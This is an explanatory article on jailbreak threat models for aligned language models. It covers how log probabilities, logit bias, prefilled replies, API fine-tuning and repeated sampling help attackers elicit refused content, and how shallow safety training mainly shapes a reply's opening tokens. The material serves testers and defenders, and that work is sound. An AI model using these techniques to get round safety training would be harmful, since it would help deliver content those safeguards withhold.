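# Jailbreak attacks on aligned language models when the attacker sees only responses and log probabilities

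## Aligned models, APIs and log probabilities

A jailbreak attack on a language model is an attempt to find an input that elicits a response the model's developers trained it to withhold. Most attackers don't have a copy of the model. They use it through an application programming interface (API), a service that takes in text from a customer's program and sends text back, and they usually see only the text of the response. Some APIs can also return log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each word or fragment of a word in the response. Developers have everyday uses for log probabilities, and an attacker with an account can request them just as easily. Understanding how useful they are to an attacker requires knowing how a model turns scores into words, how training produces refusals, and why a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next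 time.

### From scores to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write a response, a program picks one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating until the response is complete. A chat assistant's entire reply is generated this way, including the apology when it declines a request.

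The network's first product is not a probability, though. It computes a raw score for each token, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to 1. Suppose that the vocabulary held only three tokens, and that after "She poured a cup of" the model gave "tea" a logit of 5, "coffee" 2 and "milk" 0. The exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 1, which add up to 156.8, and dividing each by that total gives the probabilities below.

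| Token | Logit | Probability | Log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 5 | 0.946 | −0.055 |
| coffee | 2 | 0.047 | −3.055 |
| milk | 0 | 0.006 | −5.055 |

The last column is the natural logarithm of the one before it. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so a log probability of 0 means certainty, and less likely tokens have more negative values. "Tea" and "coffee" differ by 3 in both the logit and log-probability columns, and "coffee" and "milk" differ by 2 in both. The differences always match because taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives ln pᵢ = zᵢ − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), and the term after the minus sign (5.055 here) is the same for every token at that position. Anyone who sees the log probabilities of two tokens can therefore calculate the exact difference between their logits. They can't recover the logits themselves, since adding 10 to all three would leave the last two columns unchanged.

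The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so the log probability of the sequence is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, as OpenAI's developer guide *Using logprobs* (2023) points out. This sum falls quickly as the sequence gets longer. A response of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, has only about a 0.36 chance of being generated word for word.

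### Why one prompt gets different responses

Most systems sample the next token, meaning they draw it at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the example above, "tea" would come up about 95 times in 100 and "coffee" about 5. The model bases its next prediction on the text so far, including the chosen token, so one unusual draw can change the rest of the response.

Developers control how random the draw is with a setting called temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the three logits become 10, 4 and 0, and the probability of "tea" rises to 0.997. At a temperature of 2, they become 2.5, 1 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.766 for "tea", 0.171 for "coffee" and 0.063 for "milk". According to *Text Generation*, a set of university lecture notes by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), sharply peaked distributions lead to repetitive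 text and flat ones to incoherent text. At a temperature of 0, by convention, the system skips the draw and takes the most probable token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. OpenAI's current API reference, *Create chat completion*, gives a temperature range of 0 to 2 and a default of 1, so customers who don't change the setting get random draws.

Greedy decoding may not give the same response every time. The same reference describes a now-deprecated setting for repeatable output as best effort, without any guarantee, and measurements on open models show that output at temperature 0 can be far from repeatable.

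### How training produces a refusal

After its first round of training, on a very large body of text, a language model continues whatever text it receives. It has no particular tendency to help or refuse. Developers add both tendencies later, mostly by two methods.

Instruction tuning continues training on a smaller dataset of instructions, each paired with an appropriate response. Jurafsky and Martin describe such datasets as containing questions with answers, commands with responses, and examples of how to carry on a conversation. If the dataset includes harmful requests, each paired with a polite refusal, the model learns to give refusals a high probability after such requests.

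In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) describes it, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which people have judged one response better than the other. The developers use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score responses, and then adjust the language model to produce responses with higher scores. Direct preference optimisation, a newer method that takes less compute, drops the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. For safety training, the better response in a pair can be a refusal and the worse one the harmful content. The training objective in direct preference optimisation is a formula in log probabilities. It improves as the model's log probability for the refusal rises relative to that for the harmful response, with both measured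 against a reference model.

A model that has gone through training of this kind is an aligned model. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes both methods as ways to curb harmful outputs and warns that attackers can later target them to recover the harmful capabilities. Attackers can do this because both methods change the network's weights so that the logits make the opening words of a refusal very likely after a harmful request, but neither adds a rule that blocks forbidden requests. The softmax never reduces a token's probability to zero, because the exponential of a number is always greater than zero. The harmful response therefore remains possible, perhaps at one chance in a billion, perhaps at one in five. Providers may also put separate filters around the model, which, unlike the model's own refusals,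 can work by fixed rules.

How much this matters depends on how close to certain refusals are, which Larsen (2025) measured in *The Instability of Safety*. Larsen gave four open models from Meta, Alibaba and Google 876 harmful requests from two public test sets, worded plainly and without any attack. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draws) at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs. Averaged over the models, 7.8% of requests changed label between seeds at temperature 0, and 19.4% did at temperature 1.

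Some of that variation comes from the labelling. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with mixed results fell from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of the mixed results depended on how partial compliance was labelled. The labelling model also sometimes gave different labels to identical responses. The rest appears to be real variation in the responses. Even at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text in all five runs for only 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%, probably because rounding on graphics processors varies when they process many requests together.

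Responses to the 112 requests for copyrighted text, out of 876 requests in total, were by far the least stable, while responses to the 15 about self-harm hardly varied. For 454 of the 3,504 pairings of a request with a model, at least one of the 20 responses complied in full, and the median expected number of tries to get the first compliance in these pairings was 2. Larsen concludes, correctly, that an attacker can exploit unstable refusals by repeating the request. But an expected two tries means a compliance rate of about one half, so in many of the 454 pairings the model complied about as often as it refused. These pairings give little evidence about requests that a model refuses 99 times in 100. Twenty runs are too few to study such requests, because at a compliance rate of 1%, all 20 responses would be refusals about 82% of the time.

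All four models were also small, at 7 to 12 billion parameters, and Larsen leaves open whether larger or commercial models behave the same way. The finding that refusal is a probability does not depend on size, because it follows from how such models generate text. A tester has to measure that probability for each model and request, and it can also shift between versions of one model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work by Fraser and colleagues (2025) in which a model's overall harmfulness changed with the random seed used in later harmless fine-tuning.

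### What counts as a jailbreak

Definitions of a jailbreak differ mainly in whether they depend on the attacker's purpose or on the result. NIST's glossary defines a jailbreak by its purpose, as an attack that the system's own user makes through prompts, "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", so a failed attempt still counts. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko focus on the result. In their definition, the attacker starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and succeeds by transforming it into a different prompt that draws an unsafe response.

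A jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned model give a response that its safety training should have prevented. Defining jailbreaks by their results makes it possible to count them in tests.

The formal version of the definition by result, however, treats the model as a function with a single output for each input, so that a prompt either works or fails. This is a weakness because, when responses are sampled, a prompt has a rate of success. Suppose a plain request draws a harmful response once in 1,000 attempts and a rewritten version draws one in 20. Someone who tries the rewritten prompt once will probably see a refusal and may well give up on it. Someone who sends it 100 times has a better than 99% chance of getting at least one harmful response, which is all they need. Whether the rewritten prompt "works" depends on how often the attacker may try and what they can observe between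 attempts. They may see only the text, the text with log probabilities, or, if they hold the weights, the model's full internals.

### What developers do with log probabilities

Log probabilities have legitimate uses, probably most often in classification. To sort news headlines, a developer can ask a model to reply with only a category and then check the probability of that token. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the model classified a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra as "Art" with a probability of 97.2%, and gave "Sports" 1.4%. It classified two clearer headlines, one about a smartphone and one about public transport, with almost 100% probability. The developer can then have the system file near-certain cases automatically and send doubtful ones to a person.

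A similar guide from Google, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025), uses the difference between log probabilities to identify uncertain classifications. In its sample output for the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot.", "Neutral" has a log probability of −0.0214 and "Positive" −4.8219. The gap of 4.8 means that "Neutral" was roughly 120 times as likely (exp(4.8) ≈ 121). Dong suggests flagging a case for human review when the gap between the top two labels falls below a chosen margin, or accepting a label only above some level of confidence, such as 90%.

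Developers also use log probabilities to rank candidate responses, by summing or averaging the values for each response's tokens and keeping the best. An autocomplete feature can withhold a suggestion until the next word is likely enough, and a system that answers questions from retrieved documents can check how confident the model is that the documents contain the answer. OpenAI's guide includes a warning about this last use. In its example, a model judged whether an article held enough information to answer each of two questions, both of which the article covered only in part. The model replied "False" to one at 99.1% and "True" to the other at 99.6%. A log probability measures how strongly the model favours a token, which may still be wrong.

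OpenAI's current reference lets a customer request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, up from five in the 2023 guide, though support can differ between models. Because each list includes tokens the model did not choose, a developer sorting headlines can see how close the model came to printing "Sports" instead of "Art". Someone whose harmful request was refused may likewise see how close the model came to starting an answer. Testers therefore need to know whether this information helps an attacker get an answer and, if so, what a test of a safety measure must include before anyone relies on the result.

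## Stating what the attacker can see and do

A test result applies to one kind of attacker, so a tester has to describe that attacker before running the test. Security researchers call this description a threat model. For jailbreaks, it covers the attacker's goal, what they know before they start, their capabilities (what they can see and change) and their budget of requests, money and time. Access to log probabilities is a capability, but its value depends on the rest of the threat model. For example, an attacker with a hundred thousand requests can make much more use of the extra information than one with ten.

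### The goal

Let q be a harmful request, x the prompt the attacker sends, and y a response the model generates from x. A judge, J, which may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, reads q and y. It returns 1 if the response contains the harmful content that q asked for, and 0 if it doesn't. For each q, the attacker's goal is to find a prompt x whose response satisfies

J(q, y) = 1

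The judge has to compare the response with q, because a heavily disguised prompt may lead the model to give a harmless answer to a different question. Since y is a random draw, an attacker who sends a prompt n times, with probability p of success each time, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which the attacker reaches the goal within the budget.

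Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's definition also requires the model to refuse the plain request. Without this condition, a tester can credit an attack with content that the model gives to anyone who asks. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 harmful prompts, 50 of them plain requests, to each of seven open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their main judge counted 46% of Mistral-7B's responses to the plain requests as harmful, and none of the responses from four of the other models. A high success rate for a disguised prompt on Mistral-7B is therefore weak evidence that the disguise worked. Testers should send the plain requests too, and report both rates.

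The goal also depends on the judge. Niloy and Rahaman's main judge was a language model that labelled each response as harmful, partial, a refusal or confused. They counted the first two labels as successes, which gave a success rate of 29.1% across all responses. Counting only the responses labelled harmful gives 2.6%. A simple rule that treated a response as a refusal if it was very short or contained a stock refusal phrase gave 27.0%.

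The main judge and the rule gave similar overall success rates but disagreed widely about individual models. Under the rule, the success rate was 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.8% for its predecessor, Llama 3 8B. Under the main judge, the rates were 18.4% and 17.2%, so readers can't interpret an attack success rate unless the tester names the judge. The disagreement arose partly because the rule's phrase list contained only straight apostrophes. The rule therefore counted at least 80 refusals with curly apostrophes as successes, 49 of them from Llama 3.1 8B. Niloy and Rahaman had not validated either judge against human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm than the main judge did.

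### Knowledge, capabilities and budget

Knowledge means what the attacker knows before sending the first request. They may know which model they are attacking, which safety measure protects it and how that measure works, or only the name of a product. A static attack uses a fixed set of prompts and requires none of this knowledge, while an adaptive attack is designed for the particular safety measure, so the attacker needs some of this knowledge or enough requests to work it out.

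A common assumption is that the attacker can't see the system prompt, the instructions that an application's developer places ahead of the user's message. Niloy and Rahaman make this assumption, which is realistic for a member of the public typing into a company's chatbot but not for someone with their own API account, who writes the system prompt. The account holder also receives the log probabilities, which the chatbot's users see only if the company passes them on. One model can therefore face two attackers with different capabilities, and a company that builds on another firm's model may need to test for both.

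A threat model should also state which capabilities it leaves out. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko designed their defence for attackers who have the model's weights, read its internal values and switch off the neurons that refusals depend on. They excluded attackers who fine-tune the model, although anyone with the weights can do that. The exclusion is reasonable in a study of one weakness, but their results don't show whether the defence resists fine-tuning.

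The attacker's capabilities in the threat model should match those in the test, but often they don't. In Niloy and Rahaman's threat model, the attacker can send many queries and adjust them along the way. In their experiment, they wrote the prompts in advance, sent each one once to each model and judged a single sampled response. Their results apply to a static attacker with one try per prompt, who is weaker than the attacker in their threat model.

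The attacker's budget limits how far repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. If a prompt succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists GPT-6 Sol, released in September 2026, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the smaller GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. With a 200-token prompt and a 300-token response, 3,000 attempts cost roughly $10 on Sol and 50 cents on Luna.

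Money is therefore a weak limit on an attacker willing to repeat a request thousands of times. The provider's own limits matter more. OpenAI gives each account a monthly usage limit that depends on how much credit it has bought, and returns an error when an account's traffic rises too quickly. It may also close the account. But some attacks need few requests. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated attack in which one language model rewrites prompts for another and finds weaknesses in fewer than 20 queries. A report that a safeguard "resisted attack" therefore needs to state how many requests the attacker had.

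### A ladder of access

Attackers' capabilities differ most in how much of the model they can access. The table lists the usual levels of access, from least to most.

| Access | What the attacker gains | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | The words of each response | A direct view of how likely the model was to respond differently |
| Text with a top-k list | Log probabilities for the chosen token and the k most likely tokens at each position in the response | Values for tokens below the list, and everything inside the network |
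| Added controls, such as logit bias or writing the start of the reply | Influence over the response that doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt | The network's internal values, and any lasting change to the model |
| Fine-tuning through an API | A private copy of the model, trained on the attacker's examples | The weights themselves, and any filters the provider runs around the copy |
| Weights | Every logit, every internal value, and the freedom to change any of them | Nothing inside the model |

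Beyond reading a top-k list, a customer can influence the output with logit bias, which adds a number to the logit of a chosen token before the model draws the next one. OpenAI's help page gives a range of −100 to 100. At −100 the model will almost never produce the token, and at 100 it will produce little else. Smaller values also have large effects because the softmax is exponential, so adding 5 multiplies the token's odds by about 148. In OpenAI's example, a customer bans the word "time" after the prompt "Once upon a", and the model continues with "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary". A customer can also use logit bias to make the opening words of a refusal less likely.

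Some interfaces also let the customer write the first words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. If safety training mainly affects the start of a response, an attacker with this control may avoid much of its effect. An attacker who only reads log probabilities can't force the opening words and has to find a prompt that makes them likely.

Fine-tuning through an API is hard to classify because the customer changes the weights without seeing them. The customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a private copy of the model on them. OpenAI opened GPT-4o fine-tuning to all API users in August 2024 and added direct preference optimisation in December 2024. Developers can use this method to teach refusals, but through a fine-tuning API the customer decides which of two responses is better. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a small number of toxic examples significantly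 weakened a model's safety. They describe such attacks as requiring access to the model's parameters, but with hosted fine-tuning, an account and a set of examples can be enough unless the provider screens the examples or tests the resulting model.

The levels aren't strictly cumulative. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user tried each setting on gpt-5-chat-latest, the version of GPT-5 used in ChatGPT. The model supported logit bias but didn't return log probabilities, so a customer could influence which tokens it produced without seeing their probabilities. A tester should list each feature of an interface separately, because "API access" can mean different combinations of features.

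### What log probabilities leave hidden

An attacker with text and a top-k list has more information than one who sees only text, but most of the model remains closed to them. They can't:

- compute gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output, and which attackers who hold the weights use to direct their search for a prompt;
- read activations, the intermediate values inside the network, where researchers have found patterns linked to refusal;
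- edit the weights, for example by removing the neurons on which refusals depend;
- read reasoning that the provider hides, meaning the text some models generate before their visible answer;
- see how separate classifiers score a request or response, or the score at which those classifiers block it;
- send a request that the provider can't see.

Attackers can still learn something about the classifiers indirectly. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.6, a family of models released in July 2026, describes classifiers that check responses for misuse in cybersecurity and biology as the model writes them. The classifiers can block a response, and generation sometimes pauses for several seconds while they review it. A customer who sees a block or times a pause may be able to tell that a classifier stepped in, but doesn't see its score.

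OpenAI also offers a separate moderation model, and since June 2026 customers can request its scores for the prompt and the response along with the response itself. An attacker making many attempts could use these scores as a rough measure of harm. However, OpenAI provides this model for customers' own use, and its scores may differ from the verdicts of the classifiers that block responses. A top-k list contains only the probabilities of the model that writes the text, so it gives no information about the moderation model or the classifiers. A refusal with a 51% probability and a strict classifier behind it may be safer than a refusal with a 99% probability and no classifier, and an attacker can't distinguish between these cases using log probabilities alone.

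It matters that the provider can see the requests, because searching for a jailbreak usually takes many attempts. An attacker who adjusts a prompt hundreds of times leaves hundreds of similar requests on the provider's servers. OpenAI asks developers whose applications serve individual users to send a stable identifier for each user with every request, and since June 2026 developers have had a dashboard that shows blocked requests by identifier. These records make an attack harder only if a person or automated system notices the pattern and acts on it before the attacker succeeds. An attacker who runs an open model on their own computer leaves no such record.

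### Three meanings of "black-box"

Researchers often describe an attacker's access as "white-box" if the attacker can see inside the model and "black-box" if they can't. These terms work well at the extremes but describe access to log probabilities poorly, because log probabilities come from inside the model but are available through its public interface.

Papers disagree on whether an attacker who sees log probabilities is black-box. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko define a black-box attacker as one who has no weights or internal values but can prompt the model and observe its outputs, either as text or as probabilities. Niloy and Rahaman use "black-box" for an attacker who sends and sees only text, so an attacker who also sees a top-20 list of log probabilities falls outside their threat model. Wu and colleagues classify attacks that use logits or output probabilities as white-box because they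 consider this "partial internal access", and reserve "black-box" for attackers who see only inputs and outputs.

Each definition of "black-box" is valid, but comparing results across definitions can produce false conclusions. Suppose an attack that uses log probabilities succeeds on 80% of harmful requests against an unprotected model. Another team adds a safeguard to that model, tests it with a text-only attack and finds a success rate of 30%. If both teams report a "black-box" attack, the safeguard seems to have prevented more than half of the jailbreaks. But the text-only attack might have reached only 30% without the safeguard, in which case the safeguard had no effect on that attack. To find out, the second team would have to run the same attack, with the same access and budget, on the model with and without the safeguard.

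It is also a mistake to dismiss an attack because of its label. Wu and colleagues' survey classes logit-based attacks as white-box, but some of them might threaten a model whose weights are secret if its API returns top-k lists. Others need more than an API normally provides, such as the ability to steer the model towards low-ranked tokens. Wu and colleagues note that these attacks depend on access to probabilities and may lose effectiveness against an API that hides them. How much effectiveness an attack loses depends on which values it needs and which values the API returns.

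A reader can't tell from the label "black-box" alone what access an attacker has. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko report that their defence improves resistance to a broad range of black-box attacks, but by their definition this range could include attacks with log probabilities, attacks without them or both, so a reader has to check each attack to find out. It is better to drop the label and state the access, for example text and the 20 most likely tokens at each position, no logit bias, reasoning off, and 500 queries for each harmful request.

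### What OpenAI's interfaces return

What an attacker can see depends on the provider, the model, its settings and the date. OpenAI, which has the fullest public record, has both expanded and narrowed access to log probabilities, and access has differed between models released weeks apart.

OpenAI added log probabilities and top-k lists to its interface for chat models on 15 December 2023. At first, customers could force chosen tokens into the list by giving them a logit bias of 100, and so read values that the interface would otherwise have left out. This stopped in March 2024, after researchers had used such queries to extract part of a commercial model. OpenAI's changelog doesn't mention the change, so the evidence comes from customers. In *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on the developer forum, a user whose code relied on the combination reported that from 3 March logit bias still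 changed which tokens the model produced but no longer changed the log probabilities it returned. An attacker who relies on the list now sees only the tokens that the model itself ranks highest.

Reasoning models brought a second restriction. They generate intermediate text before their answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much. The original GPT-5 models, released in August 2025, rejected requests for log probabilities with the message that reasoning models do not support them. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, introduced a reasoning effort of "none", which turns reasoning off and was the default. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* gives the same default for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

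Log probabilities were available with reasoning off, according to evidence that again comes mostly from customers. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several models and found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned a log probability for the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned lists of up to five tokens, but the other three gave a server error when asked for two or more. Another user later obtained 20 tokens from GPT-5.4, though the same request to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini failed. The changelog for AI SDK, a software library for calling models from many providers, supports part of this account. It lists a change that enabled log probabilities for GPT-5.2 when reasoning effort is "none".

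These are unofficial reports, and the errors look more like faults than policy. They still matter to a tester, because an attacker can use whatever the interface returns, whether or not the provider meant to offer it. The number of alternatives listed also matters, because the chosen token's log probability alone doesn't show which other tokens came close.

The GPT-6 models differ in the same way. OpenAI states in its changelog that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, does not support log probabilities. *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol have no "none" setting, so they cannot return log probabilities. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra have one, which implies that they accept the request with reasoning off. The table lists the models in order of release.

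| Released | Model | Log probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | Refused | Users' tests |
| 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Returned with reasoning off, in lists of up to five | Users' tests |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Returned with reasoning off; errors for lists of two or more | Users' tests, AI SDK |
| 24 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | As for GPT-5.2 | Users' tests |
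| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | As for GPT-5.2, then 20 tokens in a later test | Users' tests |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Not supported | OpenAI's changelog |
| 22 September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Allowed only with reasoning off | Implied by OpenAI's GPT-6 guide |
| 29 September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported, as reasoning is always on | Implied by OpenAI's GPT-6 guide |
| 26 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Allowed only with reasoning off | Implied by OpenAI's GPT-6 guide |
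| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Not mentioned | OpenAI's changelog |

OpenAI's strongest models therefore tend not to return log probabilities, while several cheaper ones probably do. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, a customer could get log probabilities without changing the default reasoning effort, but GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra all default to "medium", which doesn't return them. This protects little by itself, because an attacker can usually change the default with one setting. But it does mean that a test at default settings now runs with reasoning on. A model may refuse differently with reasoning off, so such a test gives little evidence about how it behaves when an attacker can get log probabilities.

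The changelog entry for GPT-6.2 doesn't mention log probabilities, though it notes that both models work with OpenAI's two main text interfaces and that developers need to consult a migration guide. GPT-6 Astra rejects requests for log probabilities, so it's reasonable to guess that GPT-6.2 Astra does too, but testers should send a request to find out.

OpenAI's Decisions API, which launched in beta on 6 October 2026 and became generally available on 22 October, uses GPT-6 Luna to turn text and images into answers of a fixed type, such as a choice from a set. It accepts up to 400 questions per request. Confidence scores don't appear in the changelog entries. If the API did return them, they could give an attacker much of the information in a short top-k list, but only for the permitted answers. Testers should look for any number in a response that rises and falls with the model's probabilities.

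### Other providers and open models

Dong's 2025 guide shows that Google's Gemini models of that year returned log probabilities, but later models may behave differently, as OpenAI's did.

For Anthropic's Claude, the changes customers have reported concern settings other than log probabilities. In *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, an April 2026 post, a developer reported that Claude Opus 4.7 rejected custom sampling settings, such as temperature, and hid its reasoning unless the customer asked for a summary. Neither restriction determines whether a model returns log probabilities. The version of GPT-5 used in ChatGPT, for example, accepted a custom temperature but rejected requests for log probabilities.

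A shared interface standard doesn't guarantee that an attacker can see log probabilities. In January 2026 OpenAI announced Open Responses, an open specification that lets developers use one format for models from several providers. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026) includes an optional field for the number of most likely tokens to return at each position. A provider can adopt the format and leave that field empty, or support it for some models and reject it for others.

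For Claude, DeepSeek, xAI's Grok, Mistral's models and any company that hosts open models, a tester should check the provider's current API reference and then send a harmless request with log probabilities switched on. The tester should repeat this for every reasoning setting, because OpenAI's models behave differently with reasoning on and off, and record the date, the exact model version, whether the response contained log probabilities, and the longest list of them that worked. A general model name is not enough, because the model behind it can change. OpenAI's changelog lists six updates to the model behind "chat-latest" between May and November 2026. Access can also end, and OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027.

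A hosting company's settings don't limit a determined attacker if the model is open-weight, because anyone with suitable hardware can download the weights, run the model and read every logit at every position. All seven models in Niloy and Rahaman's study were open-weight. Their text-only test is informative about attacks on a hosted copy, perhaps one with filters around it, but an attacker could have had more access to the same models. A tester can reasonably use log-probability access to an open-weight model to study a hosted service, provided that they don't present the result as a limit on what attackers can do with the model.

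## What log probabilities reveal that text does not

A refusal reads the same whether the model would answer the request once in five attempts or once in 50,000. With one response, an attacker who sees only text can't tell these cases apart, but an attacker who also sees the top-k log probabilities often can.

### Counting responses and reading a number

Suppose the token that would begin an answer to a harmful request has a log probability of −10. Its probability is then exp(−10), about 0.000045, or one in 22,000. An attacker who sees only text needs about 66,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the token at least once, by the previous section's formula for repeated attempts. With log probabilities, the attacker can read the −10 from a single query if the token is on the returned list.

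Suppose the attacker rewords the prompt and the log probability rises to −8. The token's probability is now 0.00034, more than seven times what it was. An attacker who takes 100 samples from each prompt has a 96% chance of never seeing the token, and then can't tell which prompt is better. Even 9,000 samples from each would produce, on average, three appearances with the new prompt and 0.4 with the old one, which is weak evidence of a difference. With the list, the attacker sees the change from −10 to −8 after one query per prompt.

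| Log probability | Probability | Samples for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Chance of seeing it in 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.135 | 21 | Over 99.9% |
| −4 | 0.018 | About 160 | 84% |
| −6 | 0.0025 | About 1,200 | 22% |
| −8 | 0.00034 | About 8,900 | 3.3% |
| −10 | 0.000045 | About 66,000 | 0.45% |

Log probabilities add little when prompts succeed often enough to compare by sampling. If one prompt draws an answer 20% of the time and another 40%, 100 samples of each will usually tell them apart. A hedged or partial answer also suggests that the model was closer to complying than a flat refusal does. Log probabilities help most with requests that a model almost always refuses, which are the ones where developers would say that safety training has worked.

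Sampling is also cheap. At the previous section's prices and request sizes, 66,000 attempts cost about $220 on GPT-6 Sol and $11 on GPT-6 Luna. But those attempts give only a rough measurement of one prompt, and the attacker has to spend the requests and money again for every other prompt they want to compare.

Evaluators face the same problem. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that when a probability is well below 1/n, the average of n samples is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. In that study, the randomness comes from the choice of prompt because the model runs at temperature 0, but the statistical problem is the same. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, and adds that such events can become eventual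 certainties in large-scale use. At a rate of 10⁻⁷ per response, a service that generates 100 million responses should expect ten such events.

Testers can also use probabilities. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability that each test query elicits a harmful behaviour, instead of recording whether the behaviour happened. The largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, so evaluators can forecast risk for far more queries than they tested. Forecasts of misuse risk at 90,000 samples, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. That is a wide margin, but a count of zero failures in 900 samples would have given no forecast.

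The clearest measurement of how much more information log probabilities carry than text comes from research on detecting when a provider has quietly changed a model. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made 58 altered versions of each of five open models by fine-tuning them slightly, deleting weights or adding noise. They then compared three ways of telling an altered version from the original. Two used only text. One scored answers to 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other compared 50-token responses to 25 prompts. The third, their own method, sent the single letter "x" and read the log probabilities of one token of output, ten times for each version.

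At detecting changes to a model, log probabilities scored 0.915, the algebra questions 0.878 and the longer responses 0.670, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Testing hourly for a year at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer responses. Log probabilities reliably revealed the deletion of one weight in 1,024, while the algebra questions needed one in 16 to be deleted and the longer responses one in two. None of these tests involved harmful requests, so they measure how much information log probabilities contain but don't show how much of it helps a jailbreak.

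### Why the opening tokens matter

A top-k list covers one position in the response at a time. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training changes the behaviour of many aligned models mainly over the first few tokens. If so, the lists for those positions cover where most of the change occurs.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that, given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and an aligned version of Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The base versions of the two models, which had no safety training, were then forced to start each response with a refusal phrase. With the most effective of five phrases, the share of responses that GPT-4 judged harmful fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama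 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Because the base models could already continue an apology convincingly, training could make them look safe just by making the apology likely.

To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each aligned model with its base version, position by position, along the text of harmful answers that they had obtained from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the aligned model gives token i a probability pᵢ and the base model gives it qᵢ, the divergence at that position is

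D = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. For a simplified case with two possible tokens, if the aligned model gives a refusal 0.99 and the base model gives it 0.3, D is about 1.14. In both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted the next token much as the base model did.

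Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content close to 0% of the time when Qi and colleagues supplied no tokens of the answer. The rate rose to 42.1% when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57.0% when they supplied the first 40.

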